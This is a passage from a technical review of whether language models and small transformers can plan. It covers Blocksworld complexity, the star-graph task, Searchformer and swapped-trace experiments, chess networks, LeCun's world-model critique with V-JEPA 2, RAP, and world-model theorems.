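Accepting a slightly longer plan avoids the problem. Gupta and Nau's method moves blocks directly to their final places where it can and breaks deadlocks arbitrarily, and its plans are never more than twice the shortest length. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, by Slaney and Thiebaux, describes programs that handle ten thousand blocks in a second and usually produce plans much shorter than that limit.

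The complexity of planning does not explain GPT-4's failures on small Blocksworld tasks, because any valid plan counted as correct and five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways.

Some tasks take a long time just because the plan is long. To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. If f(n) is the number of moves, then

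f(n) = 2f(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. At about ten tokens per move, a model would have to write more than ten million tokens to list them all. But finding the solution takes no search, so the length of a plan is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

Futuhi and Sturtevant solved this 20-disk puzzle with a small transformer and an external memory. The network sees one instruction at a time, such as "move the top 19 disks from the left peg to the middle one", and replaces it with three simpler ones. A stack holds the instructions still waiting. With 20 disks and three pegs, there are only 120 such instructions, so the network can make a million moves by learning a small number of correct responses. The training examples contained the procedure, so the network learned to carry it out rather than discover it.

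### What a network can express and what training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve every problem in P in the sense that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find those parameters.

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied this gap for networks that check a plan without writing intermediate tokens. They asked when a network trained on short plans would also learn to check longer ones, and found that this depends on whether an action's effects in the domain always change something.

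In Blocksworld, no action makes a fact true if it is true already, so a network can find the current state by counting. In the six-step plan for the three-block task, "B is clear" starts out true. It becomes false when the hand picks up B, true when B goes onto C, and false again when A goes onto B. The total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the fact is false at the end. Attention can do this counting over the whole plan at once, without working through the states in order. So following a long plan does not always require a long sequence of computation steps, contrary to the intuition behind the constant-time argument.

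Counting fails in a domain where some actions can have no effect. Suppose a player adds red balls to a bag twice and then removes all the red balls. Two additions minus one removal gives 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The network has to find the last action that mattered. The game Lights Out is even harder. Pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the network has to work out whether each light has been switched an odd or even number of times.

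Sarrof and colleagues proved that, under an idealised form of training, transformers can learn to check plans of any length in domains where counting is enough to check them, but not in some others. The researchers also trained small transformers on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. The results were largely as predicted: the networks stayed accurate where counting was enough, lost accuracy in the bag domain, and did no better than chance on Lights Out. When the researchers rewrote Lights Out with a separate action for every combination of lights, the networks checked the longer plans perfectly.

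Earlier work by Núñez-Molina and colleagues showed that some transformers can, with the right weights, check plans in ordinary domains, including ones where counting fails. But standard training did not find weights that worked for longer plans. These negative results apply to networks that give a verdict immediately. The task is easier for a model that writes down each state.

Long text creates another problem, because the network has to find the relevant parts. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of getting the next step right eventually falls to that of a random guess as irrelevant tokens accumulate. GPT-5's valid 1,729-step plan suggests that this decline can be very slow in practice, if it occurs at all.

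### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest tasks of each size, not how common those tasks are. A planner only has to handle the tasks people give it, which may not include the hardest ones. Bylander suggested studying average rather than worst-case running time, and later showed that a planner can solve most tasks efficiently under certain assumptions about how they are distributed.

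Planning domains differ greatly in computational difficulty. The elevator tasks in Miconic need no search, however long the plans are, but Sokoban with puzzles of any size is PSPACE-complete. A model that solves huge Miconic tasks has therefore not overcome any barrier in complexity theory.

Polynomial growth can also be too fast in practice. The largest Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used have 477 blocks, and the easy method may need 954 moves. Even at one token per block, writing out the whole arrangement after every move would take about 455,000 tokens, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was limited to about 65,000. A model therefore has to record only the changes and look up the rest, which makes mistakes more likely. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have proved few lower bounds on the number of tokens a task requires, so theory seldom gives the minimum.

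These theorems describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, so they do not apply to small puzzles of fixed size. Finding shortest solutions to sliding-tile puzzles is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but the 8-puzzle always has nine squares and 181,440 solvable positions. An ordinary computer can search all of them almost instantly, and a person can learn a method that solves any of them without much search. Complexity theory therefore does not explain GPT-5's poor results on this puzzle, and the cause must be what the model learned in training or how it used its tokens.

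## Small transformers trained on planning problems

Companies seldom reveal what text their models were trained on, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a model has worked out a plan or remembered one. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on puzzles that a program generates. They know every example each model has seen, so they can test it on new ones, and they can change one part of the training at a time. It is less clear how far the results apply to a chatbot, which may have a thousand times as many parameters and has learned from far more than one puzzle.

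### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a planning puzzle with only one decision. Several arms lead out from a central node, and the network has to write the path from the centre to the end of one particular arm. The prompt lists the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal. For example, the start might be 7, the goal 4, and the links:

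1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 5→1

The arms are 7–3–9–4 and 7–5–1–8, so the answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The hard part is choosing between 3 and 5. This choice is easy if the network works backwards from 4, because only 9 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 3.

In standard next-token training, the network predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in view. This makes most of the answer very easy to predict:

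| Token to predict | Answer so far | What the network needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Work out which arm ends at 4 |
| 9 | 7, 3 | Find the link that starts at 3 |
| 4 | 7, 3, 9 | Find the link that starts at 9 |

The network soon learns to follow links, which is enough to predict every step except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", because the correct answer so far acts as a cue, like those the horse Clever Hans picked up from his questioner. After that, only the first step can teach the network to work backwards. Working backwards requires several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the answer wrong, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If the network had 10 possible operations at each of five stages, only one of 100,000 combinations would work.

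Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs of the same shape, each with different node numbers, until the networks got the training examples right. On new graphs of that shape, the networks did no better than guessing. They were right about 50% of the time on graphs with two arms and 20% of the time on graphs with five. This was true of a small transformer trained from scratch, of the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and of Mamba, a network that is not a transformer. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

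In the star-graph task, the network never learns how to choose the first step. This is different from small errors adding up, which can happen even when a model has learned a good plan.

Networks trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, solved the problem even when trained from scratch. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. Transformers can therefore represent and learn the solution, so the failure comes from the standard training objective.

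### Later fixes and objections

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict the next two tokens at each point instead of one. The networks still wrote their answers one token at a time. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, and with 500,000 training examples, they reached 100% accuracy, while networks trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50%.

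The example above suggests why this works. After writing 7, the network now has to predict 9 as well as 3. It cannot follow a link from 3 to find 9 because it has not yet written 3, but 9 is only one link back from the goal. Learning to find it is a first step towards working backwards. The researchers proved that training leads to this backward method for a simplified two-layer network and a smaller graph.

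Next-token training has weaknesses beyond the Clever Hans cheat. On trees that branch at every node, where the cheat doesn't work, next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On logic puzzles with three terms per clause, like those that Jonsson and colleagues turned into planning tasks, next-token training reached 10% and training on the next seven tokens reached 87%. On Countdown, a number game similar to the Game of 24, the gain was only from 60% to 65%. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that multi-token training consistently made networks worse at predicting the very next token.

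Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training would cause similar trouble in more complex tasks, such as writing a story whose opening depends on a backstory revealed later. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the failure is too easily avoided to support this suspicion. The task became learnable with next-token training after small changes, such as mixing arms of different lengths or sometimes choosing a goal partway along an arm. These changes add easier versions of the problem to the training examples, such as finding a goal two links away. But none of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, and the largest graph had only five arms of 15 nodes.

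Frydenlund also doubts that the task is hard because it requires planning. In one experiment, the network had to start by matching each arm's first node with its last, which involves no choice of route. Only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The difficulty seems to be following a chain of links without writing it down, which a network has to do before it can choose between arms.

In an FAQ about the original paper, Nagarajan agrees that mixing graphs of different complexity should solve the problem, but warns that training may still be inefficient. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, so the star-graph result is weak evidence that chatbots cannot plan. The result does show that a network can fit its training examples perfectly without learning to plan, even when the solution is simple.

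### Graphs stored in the network

In the star-graph task, every prompt contains a new graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used the same graph for every prompt, and the network had to learn it from example paths. The network then had to find a path between a new pair of nodes.

To do this, a network needs to know where each node's links lead and which nodes can reach the goal. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can store both kinds of information, but that training may not supply all of it. In their simplified network, the probability of moving from node i to node k on the way to goal t is proportional to

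exp(M(i, k) + V(t, k))

where M stores the links and V stores which nodes lead to which goals. Training favours M(i, k) only if some example moves directly from i to k. It favours V(t, k) only if some example passes through k, after its starting node, on the way to t.

Suppose that the network has seen three paths:

- A → B → C
- C → D → E
- A → F → G

A person looking for a route from A to E could join the first two paths at C. But none of the examples that end at E pass through B, so the network has no basis for choosing B over F as the first step from A. It has learned that B is on the way to C and that D is on the way to E, but not that B is on the way to E.

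Experiments with ordinary transformers agreed with the theory. The networks generally found accurate paths, but did much worse when the only route joined pieces of separate training examples. Wang and colleagues report consistent results for Blocksworld, treating each arrangement of blocks as a node. The networks can write paths they have never seen, but only by relying on links and destinations that occurred together in training, which is close to what sceptics mean by approximate retrieval.

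Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, that next-token training can sometimes do more. They trained each transformer on the individual links of one large star graph and on the correct first step for three-quarters of its arms, then tested it on the first step towards the ends of the remaining arms. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the transformers were right up to 100% of the time, although no training example had joined up the links of those arms.

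The networks had learned similar internal representations for nodes on the same arm, so they could choose the first step by finding the centre's neighbour most similar to the goal. The proof in *ALPINE* excludes this solution by fixing every node's representation in advance, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that their own networks failed when they did the same. For large graphs, they also had to train the networks on every link in both directions. Next-token training can therefore teach a network to combine separate facts, but whether it does depends on details of the network and the data.

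### Training on the record of a search

Most of these networks produced their answers without intermediate tokens. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to imitate A\* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A\* keeps a list of places it could explore next and chooses the one with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal.

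Lehnert and colleagues recorded every such step as text. In a maze, "create 1 0 c1 c1" means the program has added square (1, 0) to its list, one step from the start and an estimated one step from the goal. A matching "close" entry means the program has explored the square. The transformers learned to write out the whole search, including its dead ends, before writing the plan.

Transformers trained to write out A*'s search solved new mazes more often than larger ones trained only on solutions, even with a tenth as many examples. On more than 90% of test mazes, they reproduced the search exactly, in sequences thousands of tokens long. The written-out search includes the intermediate steps that are missing in the star-graph task, so the network can learn each step separately through next-token training.

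Lehnert and colleagues then had the network write several searches for each training problem. They kept those that were shorter than the original and still found a shortest plan, and trained the network further on them. The resulting model, Searchformer, found shortest solutions for 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, using up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A* program.

Kambhampati and colleagues question whether this is an improvement on A*, which is provably optimal. But the number of steps A* takes depends on its estimates of the distance to the goal. In Sokoban, these came from a simple rule that matches each box with its nearest dock, so a network that had learned better estimates could need fewer steps. The comparison also assumes that the network relies on the search its text describes, which later experiments gave reason to doubt.

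### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training transformers of about 380 million parameters on 30-by-30 mazes, with 500,000 examples for each model. They trained some models on mazes paired with their A* search traces and solutions. For the others, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze had its correct solution but the trace of a search through a different maze.

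They generated mazes in five ways. Those made by the Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first methods have no loops, while the drunkard's-walk and Searchformer methods produce more open, cave-like layouts. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each type for which the network wrote a valid plan:

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
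| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on search traces helped a great deal, even when the traces came from a different maze. These swapped traces usually helped more than correct ones, although networks trained on them never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given. Mixing correct and swapped traces gave worse results than using only one kind, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

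Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the solutions did not correct the traces. After it, the network trained on correct Searchformer traces solved 89% of Searchformer mazes, up from 56%, but the share of its correct plans that followed a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The network trained on swapped Wilson traces solved 99.5% of Wilson mazes after reinforcement learning.

Longer traces were not a reliable sign of harder mazes either. For the network trained on correct Wilson traces, trace length had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of A*'s search on new Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on Searchformer mazes. The network solved five of 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. But it solved none of the Searchformer mazes, so the low correlation there mostly describes failed attempts and is weaker evidence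 about models that succeed on unfamiliar problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that correct plans and valid traces are only loosely connected, even in networks trained on correct traces. The connection seems closer in their results for familiar mazes. When the network trained on Wilson mazes solved a loop-free maze, its trace was valid 92% to 98% of the time. In a separate experiment on mazes harder than those in training, only about half of the correct plans followed a valid trace. But a single wrong entry made a trace invalid, and these mazes required traces of about 4,000 tokens.

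### What intermediate tokens mean

In the version of their position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues use these results to argue against reading intermediate tokens as a model's thoughts. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so it doesn't train the model to keep the text before the answer meaningful. They also cite experiments in which DeepSeek-R1's long, rambling text was the most useful for training other models, but people found it the hardest to interpret. In another study, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when they also saw the intermediate tokens. The paper therefore recommends checking the answer and training models to write whatever intermediate tokens help most, whether or not people can read them.

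They accept that some of the tokens make sense to a reader, but argue that this may be accidental, perhaps because the model is imitating how people write about problems. They speculate that the tokens make a correct answer more likely by acting as an addition to the prompt, which would not require the tokens to describe a method.

The swapped traces show that a network can benefit from text that does not describe its problem, but a network trained on correct traces may still rely on the content of its traces. To test this, researchers would have to change a trace as the network generates it and see whether the plan changes too. Larger reasoning models do depend on their intermediate tokens in some way, since erasing them badly hurts performance, as the previous section described.

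The case for extending the maze results to larger models is also weaker than Valmeekam and colleagues suggest. They repeated the experiment by fine-tuning a pre-trained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written in English:

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
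| Solutions only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those of the small networks, because the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the original. But training on solutions alone improved the model at least as much on four of the five types, so the swapped traces apparently contributed little or nothing. Correct traces worked better than swapped ones on every type, and on loop-free mazes every correct plan followed a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may already have learned to solve mazes in pre-training, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The comparison still doesn't support the idea that meaningless traces work as well as correct ones in a larger model.

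Correct traces are not always an advantage either. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) compared Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning with others that answered directly, using more than 23 million logic statements. Traces tended to help when the problems were varied and short, but direct answers were better by up to 50 percentage points when the problems resembled one another and needed long chains of steps. A summary by the Kempner Institute (2026) suggests that long traces dilute the information needed to answer. As with the mazes, some correct answers followed invalid reasoning.

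The evidence supports checking a model's answer rather than relying on the intermediate tokens before it. It does not show that these tokens are meaningless in general, because their relation to the answer varies with the task and the training.

### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of how much a network can plan without writing anything down. Strong chess programs normally combine a neural network with search through possible moves, and the game has far too many positions to memorise. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to play without search. They used the chess program Stockfish 16 to score the possible moves in 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. The transformer learned to predict these scores and played the move with the highest predicted score.

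The chess transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a level typical of grandmasters, but only about 2300 against other programs. "Amortized" in the paper's title means that Stockfish did the searching in advance and the transformer learned from the results. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly describe reinforcement learning as compiling a verifier's signal into a model. The transformer's playing strength alone does not show whether it looks ahead or recognises good moves by their general features.

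Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined this question in Leela Chess Zero, another leading program. They switched off its search and studied the transformer that suggests moves. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, they disturbed the network's internal activity for individual squares. Disturbing the square where a later move in that line would land harmed the network's choice of move more than disturbing other squares usually did. A simple program that read the network's activity could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

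The disturbance changed the network's current choice, which is causal evidence that the network used information about later moves. This lookahead is still far from a full search, since the puzzles had a single best continuation and the tests covered only a few moves. One chess network learned to copy Stockfish's judgements, and the other learned from games in which a search helped to choose the moves. Neither learned from ordinary text, so their success is evidence of what a transformer can compute before giving an answer, not of what next-token training on human writing teaches it.

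## The critique that planning needs a world model and an objective

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that all planning needs a world model, which predicts what an action will do, and an objective, which measures how good or bad the result would be. Leela Chess Zero has something like both in normal play, when it combines its network with a search that uses the exact rules of chess to predict positions and a score to compare them. On LeCun's view, a system that only writes one likely token after another is not planning, even when the text it writes is a valid plan.

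### Planning as minimising a cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent made up of several modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module turns each of them into a number. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost and carries out its first action, or its first few. In symbols, starting from state s₀, the agent chooses T actions to minimise

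Σ C(sₜ) for t = 1 to T, where sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, f is the world model and C is the cost. Engineers have controlled machines in a similar way since the 1950s and call it model-predictive control. LeCun wants the agent to learn f largely by observation, as infants seem to learn about gravity and solid objects. He also wants f and C to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost.

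Classical planning fits the same formula. In the three-block task, f is the rule for applying an action, and C can be 1 for every state where the goal does not hold and 0 once it does. C adds up to 5 over the six-step plan and to 9 over a ten-step plan that backs out of a dead end.

An agent with a perfect world model can still fail if it looks only a short way ahead. Suppose the cost C instead counts how many of the two goal facts, "A on B" and "B on C", are still false after each action, and the agent plans only two actions ahead. Picking up B and stacking it on block C costs 2 + 1 = 3, while moving block C to the table costs 2 + 2 = 4. The agent therefore stacks B on C while A is still at the bottom of the tower. If it replans after every action, it will keep lifting B off C and putting it back forever. Over six actions, the correct plan costs 8 and this loop costs 9, so an agent that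 looks six actions ahead avoids the loop.

Sampling from a language model has no explicit counterpart to f or C. The program draws each token in turn from p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). LeCun (2023) compares this kind of computation to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, automatic thought, and compares planning to the slower System 2.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because choosing the most probable text also minimises a sum, the total of −log p over its tokens. But that sum measures how unlikely the text is, not how far a predicted state is from the goal. A network might also compute something like f and C internally while producing the next token, and we can't rule this out from the sampling procedure alone.

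### The compounding-error argument

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against language models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the version that he gave at New York University in September 2025. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

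P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Training can make e smaller, but for any fixed e above zero, the probability still approaches zero as answers get longer. In his slides, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable" without a major redesign.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from a mistake. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, in a 2024 interview that Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

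Error rates are unlikely to be constant, because some tokens are much harder to predict than others. In "unstack C from A", the state determines the last word once the model has written the rest. If only 10 tokens in a 1,000-token answer involve a real decision, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are practically certain, the answer has about a 90% chance of being correct. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) likewise treats the loss of reliability as dependent on how strongly an answer's tokens are correlated.

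Recovery changes the result even more. Miranda suggests a model with two conditions, on track and off track, and some chance of returning to the first from the second. If a system goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its long-run chance of being on track is

r / (r + e)

With e = 1% and r = 20%, this is about 95%, regardless of the text's length. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems but reports no results.

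Whether a planner can recover from a mistake depends on the mistake. One illegal action makes a finished plan invalid. A legal but unhelpful action does no lasting harm in Blocksworld, where the hand can undo any move, but in Sokoban it can make the goal unreachable. Intermediate tokens let a model repair mistakes before it answers, if it can detect them. GPT-4 was poor at detecting its mistakes, but reinforcement learning on final answers rewards successful repairs.

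Dependence between errors can also lower accuracy, since later tokens build on earlier mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on long Tower of Hanoi solutions than it would have if its errors were independent.

GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps shows how low the error rate can be. At an error rate of 1% per step, a plan that long would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. For an even chance of success, the rate would have to be about 0.04%, or one error in 2,500 steps. A single success could be luck, but even a 1 in 20 chance of success requires an error rate below 0.18%. If each step takes ten tokens to write, the error rates per token are a tenth of these.

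These figures include only the errors left in the final plan, after any corrections. They also come from an elevator task that repeats a simple routine, so the error rate could be much higher where each step requires a difficult choice. The formula sets no fixed limit on plan length, because e depends on the task and the model, not only on writing one token at a time.

### How V-JEPA 2 plans

LeCun's preferred alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead predicts a representation, which is a set of numbers that a network computes from the image and that can leave out unpredictable details.

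Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), working with LeCun at Meta, describe such a system in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts of each clip. The network could have succeeded by giving every clip the same representation. To prevent this, the researchers took the prediction targets from a slowly changing copy of the network, which they did not train directly.

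They then froze the network and trained a second one, a transformer with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the frames so far and the arm's position and next movement. It serves as f in LeCun's formula.

To set a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a sequence of movements is the distance between the final representation that the network predicts and the representation of the photograph:

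cost = ‖predicted representation − goal representation‖₁

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. In the speed test, a search program drew 800 random candidates, kept those with the lowest cost and drew new ones close to them, for ten rounds. The arm then made the first movement, the camera took a new picture and the program planned again. Planning each movement took 16 seconds. The same method with Cosmos, a video generator, took four minutes per movement with a tenth as many candidates.

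The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate demonstrations. These are the average success rates, with ten trials per task in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
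| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better on every task that involved an object, without practicing any of them. But for the longest tasks, picking up and placing an object, people had already chosen the subgoals and their order, which is much of what Kambhampati and colleagues mean by planning. The model received three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps.

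The system needed the photographs because it looked only a short way ahead. In the speed test, it considered one movement at a time. An agent that only tries to get closer to a final photograph can get stuck in the same way as the block-stacking agent that looked two actions ahead. Assran and colleagues say that planning further ahead is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate.

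The second difficulty is that LeCun's objection to language models, that errors build up in autoregressive prediction, also applies to V-JEPA 2-AC, which feeds each predicted representation back in to predict the next. A fresh camera image after every movement keeps the errors from building up, but a language model that sees the result of each action has the same advantage. Error accumulation is therefore a weak reason to prefer either approach.

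LeCun has continued this work outside Meta. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in backing. According to the article, research papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 support the JEPA training method but also show that current models remain brittle. LeCun's publication page at Mila, a Quebec research institute, describes GRASP, a planner meant for longer tasks. GRASP adjusts all the intermediate states and actions together until they form a consistent path to the goal, instead of predicting one state after another.

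In July 2026 LeCun was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The models' rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover what each action does, is evidence against that claim for planning in general. The claim is more plausible for robots, which need to predict the results of physical movements that people rarely describe in words.

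### Language models as their own world model

A language model can also supply the parts that LeCun says are missing. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one prompt to have a model propose actions and another to have the same model predict the state each action would produce. They called the method Reasoning via Planning (RAP).

A separate program ran the search, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. In each round, the program follows promising actions through the tree, adds new actions and predicted states at the end, continues to a stopping point and uses the rewards to update its estimates. At state s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

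Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the estimated future reward, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the action there. The second term favours actions the program has seldom tried, and w sets how strongly.

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on small Blocksworld tasks with LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model than GPT-4:

| Method | 2-step tasks | 4-step tasks | 6-step tasks |
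|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one answer | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten answers | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one answer | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Extra attempts do not explain the improvement, since ten separate answers from LLaMA-33B hardly helped. In one example, the model first achieved a subgoal that blocked the other, as in the three-block task. RAP made the same mistake in its early rounds but then tried other routes and found a valid plan. In a later experiment on the full set of about 600 tasks, RAP raised the success rate of the larger Llama-2 70B from 5% to 51%, though it still solved only 9% of the tasks that needed 12 steps.

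In RAP, however, ordinary software listed the legal actions in each state, so the language model did not have to check preconditions. The reward also depended partly on how many parts of the goal the predicted state satisfied, with a very large bonus for satisfying them all. RAP therefore shows that a 2023 model could predict the effects of actions well enough for a search to use the predictions, but the search and much of the objective came from outside the model.

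*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models used as world models, traces this division of labour to slightly earlier work and says that many later systems adopted it. The survey also treats RAP as a sign that search can substitute for a much larger model. LLaMA-33B with RAP did solve more tasks overall than GPT-4 (64% against about 48%), but the two were almost level on six-step tasks.

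LeCun's critique is strongest against a model that must answer immediately. RAP has a world model, an objective and a search procedure, and an autoregressive language model makes all its predictions. A reasoning model can write candidate actions, the resulting states and changes of plan in its intermediate tokens, without an external search program.

### What a general agent must have learned

Another reply is that a network may learn a world model without anyone building one in. As evidence, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which a program could read the state of a game board from a network's internal activity. Changing that activity changed the network's moves as if the board had changed. But a planner needs more than the current state, because a world model in LeCun's sense must also predict the next one.

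Richens and colleagues prove that any sufficiently general agent must have learned such predictions. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and its rules never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the full state.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The agent can pursue goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, including a choice between such sequences. It achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

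Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of it, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 70%, δ is 10% and the agent can handle 101 subgoals in a row, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points. With 1,001 subgoals, it is within about 2 points.

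In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose that a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70% of attempts. An experimenter asks the robot either to press the left button and then succeed on at most k of the next ten attempts, or to press the right button and then succeed on more than k. The robot cannot control how often the gripper succeeds, so its best option is to press the button for the likelier result. For k = 6 that is the right button, since the probability of more than six successes is 65%. For k = 7 it is the left button, since the probability of seven or fewer is 62%. From the switch between 6 and 7, the experimenter can infer roughly how reliable the gripper is, so the robot's way of choosing must contain that information.

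Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error.

The theorem does not cover an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best possible choices of such an agent put no useful limit on the probabilities. But the theorem concerns the goals an agent can achieve, and a model that writes valid plans achieves goals that take many steps, so writing one token at a time does not by itself exempt a language model.

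Language models usually choose tokens partly at random and often see only part of the situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases, provided that δ is below one half. But when the agent cannot see the full state, the theorem's goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if speed matters.

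The theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which is true in Blocksworld but not in Sokoban. Its condition on success is also demanding. GPT-5 failed most of the 8-puzzles it attempted without tools or repeated tries, so the theorem guarantees little about what GPT-5 had learned about that puzzle. Failure also doesn't prove that a world model is missing, since an agent can have an accurate model and use it badly.

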